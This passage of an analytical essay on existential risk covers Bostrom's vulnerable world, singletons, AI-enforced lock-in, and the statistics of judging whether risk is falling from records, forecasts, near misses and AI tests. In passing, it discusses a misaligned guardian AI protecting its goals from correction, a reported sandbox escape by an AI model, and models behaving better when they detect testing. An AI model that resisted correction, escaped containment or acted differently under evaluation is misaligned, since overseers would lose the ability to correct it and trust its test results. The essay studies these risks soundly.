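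*Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's argument, defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. This is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe, because many civilisations could recover from losses of that size.

Bostrom illustrates the hypothesis with ways history could have gone differently. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and batteries, a few people in every million might use one, destroying hundreds of cities. If nuclear submarines had been easy to track, either superpower might have escaped retaliation by striking first, and both would have known it. A technology could also have a danger that nobody foresaw. In 1954, the Castle Bravo bomb test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the 6 that American scientists had predicted,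 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one showing that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

Suppose people draw ten powerful inventions from the urn each century, each with a 0.1% chance of ending humanity when it first appears. The risk is about 1% per century until the inventions run out. If only 200 remain, the total risk levels off at about 18%. But dangerous inventions don't go away once people have survived their arrival. Bostrom thinks destruction might keep its advantage over protection even at *technological maturity*, when people have discovered nearly everything they could. In that case, a constant danger would remain after the inventions ran out.

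Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world stable. Halting technological development altogether is hardly realistic, and it would sacrifice so much that he counts it as an existential catastrophe in itself. A more modest policy would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but it only delays the danger if protection is permanently harder than destruction.

Another possibility is to change people's motives. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to use an easily available weapon of mass destruction would reduce the risk from such weapons by only 5 or 10%. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number needed to devastate civilisation lies between the old total and the new one, and nobody knows in advance whether it would take one attacker or thousands.

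The remaining options are extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers check whatever it flags. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. Policing inside each country would not stop countries from attacking each other, so some vulnerabilities would also require global governance. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of either option, but warns readers not to conclude that he thinks the objections are weak.

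### A single agency at the top

A world that had both would be close to what *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) calls a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code could be one, if everyone followed it and it required them to favour others who did. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

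All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race or preventing groups from wasting resources in a rush to colonise space. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. He also thought a singleton with good enough surveillance and security technology might be stable forever.

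No government has come close to permanent stability. Rulers die, their successors want different things, rivals invade, and inventions upset the balance of power. An AI singleton might avoid all of these problems, so Thorstad leaves out a lot by setting aside the possibility that AI could keep risk low permanently.

### How AI could make an arrangement last

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman say that a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was truly uncertain and some event rules out most of the possibilities. On this definition, society can still change after a lock-in, but only within a much narrower range.

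Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, summarises their mechanism. It starts with a dominant power, such as a country, an alliance or a company, that wants to preserve some constitution forever. The power would take four steps:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
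2. It gives this AGI the means of enforcement, for example by making every military and police robot obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how the system behaves) in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check that newer versions, which learn and change as they work, still have the same goals.

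The last step has no human equivalent. Forethought compares it to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court was unsure what the American constitution meant. An AGI also doesn't age. Its designers could choose the values of the AI systems that made up most of the later population, and perhaps those of human children too, which could prevent any later generation from wanting something else.

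Keeping risk low may not require a dominant power. Two countries could each build their military AI to obey a treaty, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to be sure they would comply. A balance of power might also last if defence became permanently easier than attack. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes this as plausible for star systems, because they are far apart and defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever an attacker wanted. But castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them.

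Keeping the data intact is probably the easiest part. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day, which is roughly the rate for ordinary computer memory. A single bit would then have about a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without flipping. If the system stored every bit five times and reset all five copies to the majority value each day, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) would have a 99.99% chance of lasting that long without an error. Accidents could still destroy a whole site. If each of five sites had a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day, and the system replaced lost sites within a day, the chance of never losing all five at once in a billion years would be 99.96%.

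Together, these precautions take 25 times as much storage. That would be a lot for all of a civilisation's data, but little for a few crucial files such as the guardian's goals.

### Whether the risk would keep falling

With a fixed number of copies, the petabyte described above has a constant error rate of about 1 in 10 trillion a year. Storing each bit seven times instead of five would make errors about 19 billion times rarer, and adding a sixth site would make a total loss a thousand times rarer. A guardian that occasionally added copies could keep these yearly risks falling fast enough for their sum to stay finite, as Sandberg and Armstrong's theorem requires.

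Forethought describes a more general way for control to become more secure over time, which it calls "lock-in escape velocity". A new world government might be confident of staying in power for only ten years. In that time it could find ways to secure the next twenty years, then use those twenty years to secure the following forty, and so on.

Whether power gained in this way would last forever depends on what "secure" means. Suppose each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 5% chance of losing control in each. Its yearly risk halves from one stage to the next, but after twenty stages, or about ten million years, it has only a 36% chance of still being in power, and that chance keeps falling towards zero. The same happens with a hazard rate that falls in proportion to 1/t. If the chance of failure per stage also halved each time, starting at 5%, the government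 would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever. So longer stages are not enough, and the government would also have to become more reliable from one stage to the next.

The hazard rate could fall for reasons that don't depend on each generation choosing to make sacrifices. Forethought expects disruptive invention to slow as people use up the possible discoveries, and eventually to stop at technological maturity. Advanced AI should also get better at forecasting, and could help manage floods, diseases and most other natural dangers.

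If some technologies always favour destruction, however, safety would still depend on the guardian never failing. If it had a one in a million chance of breaking down each year, and half of all breakdowns ended in catastrophe, the hazard rate would be 1 in 2 million a year. That would satisfy almost any safe-state standard now in use, but the total risk over a million years would be about 39%. To meet the declining-hazard standard, the guardian would have to keep making breakdowns rarer, which probably means changing itself. Each change could introduce a new fault, and Eubanks's argument about self-modifying systems suggests that no general test could rule out all such faults.

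The mechanism also assumes that developers have solved the alignment problem to a very high standard, because nobody could otherwise build a guardian that faithfully enforces a constitution for a million years. Solving it that well would already remove much of the danger from AI. If developers wrongly believed they had solved it, the system might use the same backups and checks to protect its own goals from correction.

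### Preserving the wrong aims

Error correction would preserve a mistaken goal as reliably as a good one, because comparing each new version with the original shows only whether the goal has changed. An AGI might apply its constitution exactly as the drafters would have wished and still do terrible things in circumstances they never imagined.

The people in charge may have terrible aims to begin with. Forethought asks readers to imagine that Stalin could have made digital copies of himself in the 1950s and put one in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. A later dictator who could design citizens to sincerely approve of the regime might not need a police force. Forethought also thinks people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

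States have often gone bad, but other states limited the damage. Bostrom points out in *What is a Singleton?* that a badly run country may fall behind its competitors or be invaded. Its people can leave, it can import better technology, and reformers can point to happier places. A bad singleton would have no outside societies to correct it in these ways. Bostrom suggests that a good one could reduce the danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within its borders, though they would help only if the singleton let them overrule it when it went wrong.

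Both a guardian and an endless halt to AI development could replace other existential risks with the risk of permanent tyranny, but with a guardian, most of that risk comes at the start. Suppose the hazard rate would otherwise stay at 0.1% a year, and a guardian would eliminate this risk but have a 20% chance of enforcing a permanent tyranny. Without the guardian, total risk would take about 223 years to reach 20%, so someone who cares only about the next century should refuse the guardian. Someone who cares about the next million years should accept it if the only alternative is never to have one.

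They can usually wait instead. Ten more years without a guardian would add about one percentage point of risk. If research in that time could reduce the chance of tyranny from 20% to 19%, waiting would be slightly better, even for someone who cared only about the very long run. An irreversible step therefore calls for much more preparation than the low risk that follows it might suggest.

Every copy of a guardian would also share any flaw in the original, so the copies could all fail together. Independent systems with different designs could watch one another, but letting any one of them veto an emergency response would make the world easier to attack. Without that veto, they would offer little protection against a flawed leader.

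### Safety at the cost of a worse future

A self-maintaining arrangement might do lasting harm without being an existential catastrophe. Forethought describes a hypothetical world where small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero, but it would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. The expected value of the future would therefore be lower with the government (95% of what it could be) than without it (99%).

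The example is an argument against Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, which advises people acting for the good of the world to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. But the example includes only this century's bioweapon risk. If the same 1% risk returned every century and nothing else could remove it, the total risk would pass 5% in the sixth century, and the world government would become the better choice. Accepting a permanent loss makes more sense when the danger it removes would otherwise continue.

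Bostrom could defend Maxipok by denying that the 5% loss would last. He has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path, so that futures are mostly either very good or very bad. Forethought replies that a future dictator might learn what was morally best and not care, or might avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide up space and use their shares in very different ways, giving a future anywhere between worthless and ideal. These are strong objections to the claim that nearly all surviving civilisations would converge, but they don't show that a particular 5% loss would be permanent. That depends on whether the government could prevent later generations from changing course.

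Forethought thinks there is a reasonable chance of lock-in this century, and that it is at least as likely as extinction. *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that about a third of the uncertainty over the future's value, measured as variance, will be settled this century, mostly by events other than extinction or AI takeover. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) also treats value lock-in as a separate challenge from AI takeover. These are judgements about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and the arguments for them are better evidence that lock-in is possible than of how likely it is.

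Sceptics can point out that almost nothing in politics has lasted, so the effects of today's choices will probably wash out. Forethought replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. This is a fair reply to the claim that constant change in the past guarantees constant change in the future, but it gives no reason to think that society is settling into a lasting state. Holden Karnofsky, who made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century in history, lists it among the weakest parts of that case in *Weak point in “most important century”* and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The blog Overcoming Bias had criticised him on the same point.

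If the sceptics are right that no regime can last a million years, people don't have to fear a permanent tyranny, but they also can't rely on a regime to keep risk low forever. Anyone hoping to end the acute risk period would have to find some other reason for risk to keep falling.

One compromise is to make the arrangement temporary. Forethought recommends clauses that require governments to renew major international laws and treaties, and suggests delaying irreversible decisions. A guardian with a fifty-year term would give people time to find its faults. But as with a temporary halt, low risk during the term would not be evidence of low risk afterwards.

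Forethought's March 2026 article *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* argues that waiting has a drawback too, because some agreements are possible only while people don't know how things will turn out. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of becoming dominant through AI. Both might now prefer a guaranteed half of the benefits to that gamble, and with less to lose from coming second, they would have less reason to race. Once one of them had won, it would have no reason to sign. But the deal would be worth signing beforehand only if it bound the winner for a very long time, so a clause that let later generations correct the deal's mistakes might also let the winner escape.

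## Judging from evidence whether risk is low and still falling

Suppose people rely on one of these mechanisms, and some decades later someone has to decide whether it has worked. The most obvious evidence, that no existential catastrophe has happened, puts only a very loose upper limit on the yearly risk and gives almost no information about whether that risk is falling.

### What a clean record rules out

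If the hazard rate has stayed constant at h, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is exp(−hn). That chance drops to 5% when hn is about 3. A clean record of n years therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, constant rates above about

3/n.

Thirty years without an existential catastrophe would rule out only risks above about 10% a year. At the yearly risk of about 0.2% implied by Ord's estimate for this century, humanity would have a 94% chance of getting through thirty years. Ruling out a risk of 0.1% a year would take 3,000 years without a catastrophe, and ruling out 0.01% a year (the most that would keep the risk over a century to 1%) would take 30,000.

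The record for AI is even shorter, because it starts only once systems able to cause an existential catastrophe exist. Three years without a catastrophe after that point would rule out only hazard rates above 1 a year, and a rate of 1 a year means a 63% chance of catastrophe within twelve months.

Estimating the yearly risk from a clean record, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, requires a starting assumption. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes how Laplace derived the rule that Cotton-Barratt applied to his sailors. Laplace imagined drawing only white balls from an urn that was equally likely to hold any fraction of black ones. After thirty years without a catastrophe, the rule gives a risk of 3.1% a year, more than ten times the rate implied by Ord's own estimate. Most of the difference comes from Laplace's assumption that, before any evidence, a yearly risk of 90% is as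 plausible as one of 0.1%.

A clean record is even less useful for detecting a trend. Take three worlds from earlier examples:

- In the flat world, risk stays at 0.1% a year.
- In the falling world, it starts at 0.5% and halves every twenty years.
- In the worsening world, it starts at 0.01% and doubles every ten years.

The three worlds have a 97%, 91% and 99% chance of getting through the first thirty years. Thirty years without a catastrophe are therefore slight evidence for the worsening world, because it started out safest, even though its total risk reaches 77% by year 100.

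### Why survivors' records mislead further

A clean record is also subject to *observer selection*, because anyone who looks up their own species' record will find no extinction in it, however high the risk was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked for this bias when they set their limits on natural risk.

Survival can still be evidence that risk is low. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets, half with a hazard rate of 10% a year and half with 0.1%. After thirty years, about 25 of the dangerous planets and 485 of the safer ones still have people on them. A survivor who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should think it is probably a safer one. But people on the 25 dangerous planets have also survived thirty years, so they will wrongly draw the same conclusion.

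Survival is harder to interpret if the danger is the same everywhere, for example because some technology is either survivable for nearly every civilisation or deadly for nearly all of them. Then either about 970 planets survive or about 50 do. On one view, a survivor should favour the first possibility by 970 to 50. On another, there would be survivors in both cases, so their existence is not evidence for either possibility.

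Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) examine a related problem in *Universal Doomsday*. If humanity settles the galaxy, it might eventually include a billion times as many people as a civilisation that ends early, and people alive now would be among the very first. According to the traditional doomsday argument, someone who regards themselves as a randomly chosen human should find it extremely unlikely that they would be born so early in such a long history. If they initially gave a long future a 50% chance, they should lower that to about one in a billion.

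Allowing for many civilisations makes the argument much weaker. Every civilisation has early members, whether or not it lasts, so we can't tell from being early which kind we belong to. But being early does suggest that long-lived civilisations are rare, since otherwise most people would live late in one. Gerig and colleagues assume complete uncertainty about the fraction of civilisations that survive, and that a long-lived one has a million times as many people. The chance of a long future then falls from 50% to about 7%. If there are two independent threats to survive, it falls from 25% to about 1%.

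The result also depends heavily on how many unknown threats people allow for. In two of the paper's examples, humanity has about a 40% chance of a long future before the argument is applied. (The text gives about 80%, but the formulas give 40%.) The argument lowers this to about 2% in one example and 4 in a million in the other, which treats a large number of threats as more likely. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin disagree among themselves about whether we should think of ourselves as randomly chosen from everyone who might have existed, an assumption that would cancel the argument completely.

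I would not expect anyone to settle a practical question with an argument this sensitive to its assumptions.

 
It also concerns humanity's long-run chances, and gives no estimate of the hazard rate in any particular year.

### Real and apparent falls

An estimate of risk can fall while the risk itself stays the same. Suppose the hazard rate is constant but unknown, and is equally likely to be 1% or 0.001% a year. The expected rate is then about 0.5%. Each quiet year makes the higher rate less plausible, so the expected rate drops:

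| Quiet years so far | Probability that the rate is 1% | Expected yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 30 | 43% | 0.43% |
| 100 | 27% | 0.27% |
| 300 | 5% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.001% |

Through the table, the estimator learns which of the two worlds they probably live in. Neither world becomes safer, and the chance of surviving forever is zero in both.

This is one way to produce the *Lindy effect*, the tendency for things that have lasted longer to have longer futures. A book in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one in print for three. Ord shows that uncertainty alone can produce the effect, though people often explain it by saying that things grow more robust as they survive shocks. His example is a radioactive atom of unknown half-life. The longer it goes without decaying, the longer we should expect it to last, although the atom hasn't changed. He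 calls this an "evidential" increase in robustness, as opposed to a causal one.

Ord also calculates how fast the estimate falls. If the constant rate is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, the expected rate after t years without a catastrophe approaches 1/t, or about 1% a year after a century and 0.1% after a thousand years. Even if the risk itself fell at that pace, it would fall too slowly to meet the declining-hazard standard.

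The estimate can fall even while the danger grows. Suppose the hazard rate rises in proportion to time, with the same kind of uncertainty about how steeply it rises. The expected rate after t years then approaches 2/t. Between year 100 and year 200 it drops from 2% to 1% a year, although the true rate has doubled, because surviving that long is strong evidence that the danger started out very small. The effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially. It fades if people are certain that the rate is above some minimum, as in the table, where the expected rate levels off at 0.001%.

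The same mathematics applies to discounting in economics. As Ord explains, Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about which constant discount rate is correct makes the effective rate decline over time. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, the effective rate is 3% now but falls to about 1.1% after a century, because by then the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average. The declining rate is the correct one to use when deciding how much to invest for the distant future. Similarly, long-term planners should use the falling estimate of risk in the table, but they shouldn't cite it as evidence that a safety policy is working.

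We can separate the two kinds of fall by considering someone who already knew last year's true hazard rate. Another quiet year would not change their estimate, but they might well lower it if they learned that laboratories had installed better containment, or that a vaccine now worked against a whole family of viruses. A real fall needs a cause of this sort. Ord notes that we could tell the difference by inspecting individual objects closely or by running repeated experiments on one of them. Nobody can rerun civilisation, so for humanity as a whole we can only use inspection.

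### Turning forecasts into yearly rates

Forecasts avoid the need to wait for centuries of data, but most of them give a total risk by some date. To turn a total risk P over n years into a constant yearly risk, the formula is

1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 10% risk between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100 comes to about 0.14% a year. The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, which the forecaster may not believe. All three paths below have a 10% total risk by 2100:

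| When the danger comes | Yearly risk in 2030 | Yearly risk in 2100 | Total risk by 2200 if the 2100 rate continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly throughout | 0.14% | 0.14% | 22% |
| Entirely in the next ten years | 1.05% | 0 | 10% |
| Entirely in the last ten years | 0 | 1.05% | 69% |

Forecasts for several dates can be used to recover part of the path of risk over time. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) does this for engineered pandemics, using forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In the tournament, about 170 people debated long-term dangers and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with very good records on short-term questions.

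One question asked for the probability that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. The biosecurity experts' median answers were 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. The chance of avoiding such a pandemic until 2050, for a world that had avoided one until 2030, is therefore 0.92/0.9878, or about 93%. Taking the twentieth root gives a yearly risk of about 0.35% for those two decades. Clancy repeated this for each period:

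| Forecasters | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters, adjusted | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Biosecurity experts, adjusted | 0.18% | 0.41% | 0.13% |

In the experts' unadjusted figures, risk doubles and then falls by 86%, which resembles a time of perils. Some of that fall reflects other expectations about the century. A forecaster who expects AI to transform the world, or something else to end it, before 2100 will give a lower probability to a pandemic late in the century, even if they think biotechnology will remain just as dangerous. Clancy used other tournament answers to estimate that experts saw about a 30% chance of such a change by 2100, compared with under 4% for superforecasters. Removing this effect, as the adjusted rows do, more than doubles the experts'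 risk for 2050–2100, to 0.13%, and shrinks the later fall to just under 70%.

Even the adjusted decline is weak evidence. There were only 14 biosecurity experts, and Clancy notes that most of the changes between periods are much smaller than the spread of opinion. The calculation also subtracts one group median from another, so the resulting path may not match any single forecaster's view.

Clancy's estimates for extinction are further from what the forecasters wrote. Their median probabilities of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 were 0.01% for superforecasters and 1% for experts. Clancy assumed that the danger would jump once, in about 2037 or 2038, and then stay constant until civilisation changed fundamentally. This gave yearly extinction risks of 0.00016% (1 in 625,000) and 0.02286% (1 in 4,375). The superforecasters' rate is well within the limit for a 1% risk budget over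 a century, while the experts' rate is more than twice the limit. Neither figure is evidence that the risk will be flat, because Clancy assumed this when calculating them.

### How far to trust the forecasters

The experts' estimate of the yearly extinction rate is about 143 times the superforecasters', so whether risk is judged low can depend entirely on which group one believes. Clancy gives the superforecasters about a 3 in 4 chance of being right. If the experts' estimate has the remaining 25% chance, the expected rate is about 1 in 17,000 a year, which is still 36 times the superforecasters' estimate.

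One of Clancy's reasons is that participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to expect less risk. Among experts, the best fifth put the total risk of extinction by 2100 at 1.1%, and the worst fifth put it at 32%. Another is that some people seem to be pessimistic about everything, including risks with no obvious connection to AI. The third of participants most worried about AI gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%.

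Clancy's evidence from track records is weaker. In an earlier project, experts estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Their central estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one occurred. If 2.75 was the correct expected number and attacks were independent, there would be about a 24% chance of seeing one or none.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them overall. Their accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to side with either group.

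The recent record on AI is a reason to be cautious about forecasts from both superforecasters and AI experts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd expected faster progress than most, and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

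Forecasters did better on some other questions. Most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were close on most of the benchmarks it examined. On FrontierMath, which tests mathematics, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the ability that matters most to someone worried about AI-assisted attacks.

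The errors continued into 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

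Someone who underestimates AI's abilities doesn't necessarily underestimate existential risk, because more capable AI could also strengthen defences. But the mistake does affect their estimate of when the risk will occur. They might put the total risk from AI at 10% because they expect AGI around 2050, the median date in the institute's survey. If AGI arrives in 2030 instead, they could keep the 10% estimate and still have been badly wrong about the yearly risk in the 2030s.

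Forecasts can also move back and forth for reasons that have little to do with safety. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks when several commentators expected AGI. Their dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in 2026. An estimate of near-term yearly risk based on those dates would have fallen in 2025 and risen again a few months later.

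Good scores on short-term questions are also weak evidence that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities accurately. If a catastrophe doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and one who gave it a 0.01% chance both look right. It would take about 300 independent forecasts of 1%, none followed by a catastrophe, to show with 95% confidence that 1% was too high.

### Near misses, models and tests

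*Near misses* are much more common than catastrophes, and people survive to count them. A possible AI example is the OpenAI model's escape from its sandbox, though nobody has shown that it came close to causing an existential catastrophe. If serious incidents happen once every two years and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, the hazard rate is 0.05% a year.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is hard to estimate. Suppose there have been m near misses in n years and none became a catastrophe. By the same reasoning as before, this rules out only a chance above about 3/m that a near miss ends in catastrophe. Multiplying by the yearly rate of near misses, m/n, gives 3/n, the same limit we got from n years without a catastrophe. So counting near misses doesn't tighten the limit. Investigators have to find out how close each one came to catastrophe, for example by checking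 how many safeguards had failed and whether the remaining ones were independent.

Near misses could be more useful for detecting a trend, provided that people keep looking equally hard for them. Even so, a fall from ten incidents in one decade to five in the next could be chance. If the underlying rate hadn't changed, fifteen incidents would split at least that favourably about 15% of the time. Reporting can also change. Companies that start investigating small failures will record more incidents even as they become safer, and companies that fear regulation may record fewer.

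*Models of particular dangers* can estimate risks that have no history. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones. They divide possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. The teams would then repeat the process.

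The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the amount of explosive, the quantity of radioactive caesium and the wind direction. This much detail lets people check each step, which can show that a frightening scenario is implausible or that a neglected one is serious.

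Adding up the risks from known dangers can make a steady risk seem to rise. If analysts have found twenty dangers that each carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, the total is about 0.02% a year. When they find ten more, it becomes 0.03%, even though those ten already existed. It is also a mistake to treat the total as complete. Suppose analysts carefully estimate the risk at one in a million a year, but there is a 1% chance that they have missed something and the true risk is 1% a year. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000 a year, a hundred times their estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error.

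Models have an advantage over every kind of historical record for judging trends, because they include causes. Under Sotos's model, for example, anyone who claims that the danger is falling has to say whether fewer people can end civilisation or each of them is less likely to do it, which others can then try to check.

*Tests of AI systems* come closest to the repeated experiments that Ord mentions, since developers can run the same model thousands of times. Tests of capability, such as FrontierMath and METR's tasks, help show which dangers are possible. A model that can't complete any step of an attack adds little risk of that attack, so a poor result can support a claim of low risk if the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed. The results published in 2026 mostly count against such a claim. Within three weeks of the opening of the institute's survey, the longest tasks that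 AI could reliably complete went from 1.5 hours to just over three. That trend doesn't measure existential risk, but it means safeguards have to improve quickly just to keep the risk constant.

Behavioural tests check whether a model would do something dangerous that it could do. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times in situations that tempt it to disobey its operators, and it never does. They can be 95% confident that it disobeys in less than about 0.3% of such situations. If the model meets similar situations a million times a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures a day. The test also has to resemble real use, and a model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Some rare failures matter only when a model has a real chance of escaping human control, and a realistic test for those could itself be dangerous.

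A better test score for a newer model is also not enough to show that risk is falling. If the failure rate falls from 8% to 1% while use grows tenfold, the number of failures rises by a quarter. Each failure may also do more harm, since the newer model can do more. To show that behaviour has really improved, testers would need scenarios that developers had not trained against and an independent way to check why the model behaved well, such as examining its internal workings.

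### The evidence each standard needs

To meet a safe-state standard, people need a defensible upper estimate of the current hazard rate from all sources, with an allowance for dangers they have missed. If the threshold is strict, this estimate has to come mostly from models and tests, because the historical record is too short. The standard is still easier to apply than one that requires risk to keep falling, because people can inspect today's laboratories, weapons and AI systems and use what they find in their models.

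The estimate also holds only for a limited time. A test of this year's AI systems is little help in judging next year's if the new ones are much more capable, and an inspection of laboratories goes out of date when cheaper equipment lets people work outside them. Someone who declares the acute risk period over on this basis should say what would make them withdraw that judgment.

Meeting the declining-hazard standard requires evidence that something is already lowering risk, and a reason to expect it to keep doing so after conditions change. A decade without a catastrophe doesn't provide either, and neither does a fall in forecasters' estimates, unless the forecasters can point to something that has become safer. A measured fall in one danger is better evidence, but other dangers may be growing. If AI risk drops from 0.1% to 0.05% a year while biological risk rises from 0.02% to 0.1%, their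 combined risk rises from about 0.12% to 0.15%.

Even a well-supported decline can stop. Suppose risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every twenty years. If that continued forever, humanity would have about a 96% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Now suppose each twenty-year stage ends with a 10% chance that the risk stops falling for good. The chance of surviving 10,000 years drops to about 60%, and the chance of surviving forever drops to zero, because the decline eventually stalls and leaves a constant yearly risk. Indefinite survival would be possible only if permanent stalls became less likely over time, or if people could restart the decline after each stall.
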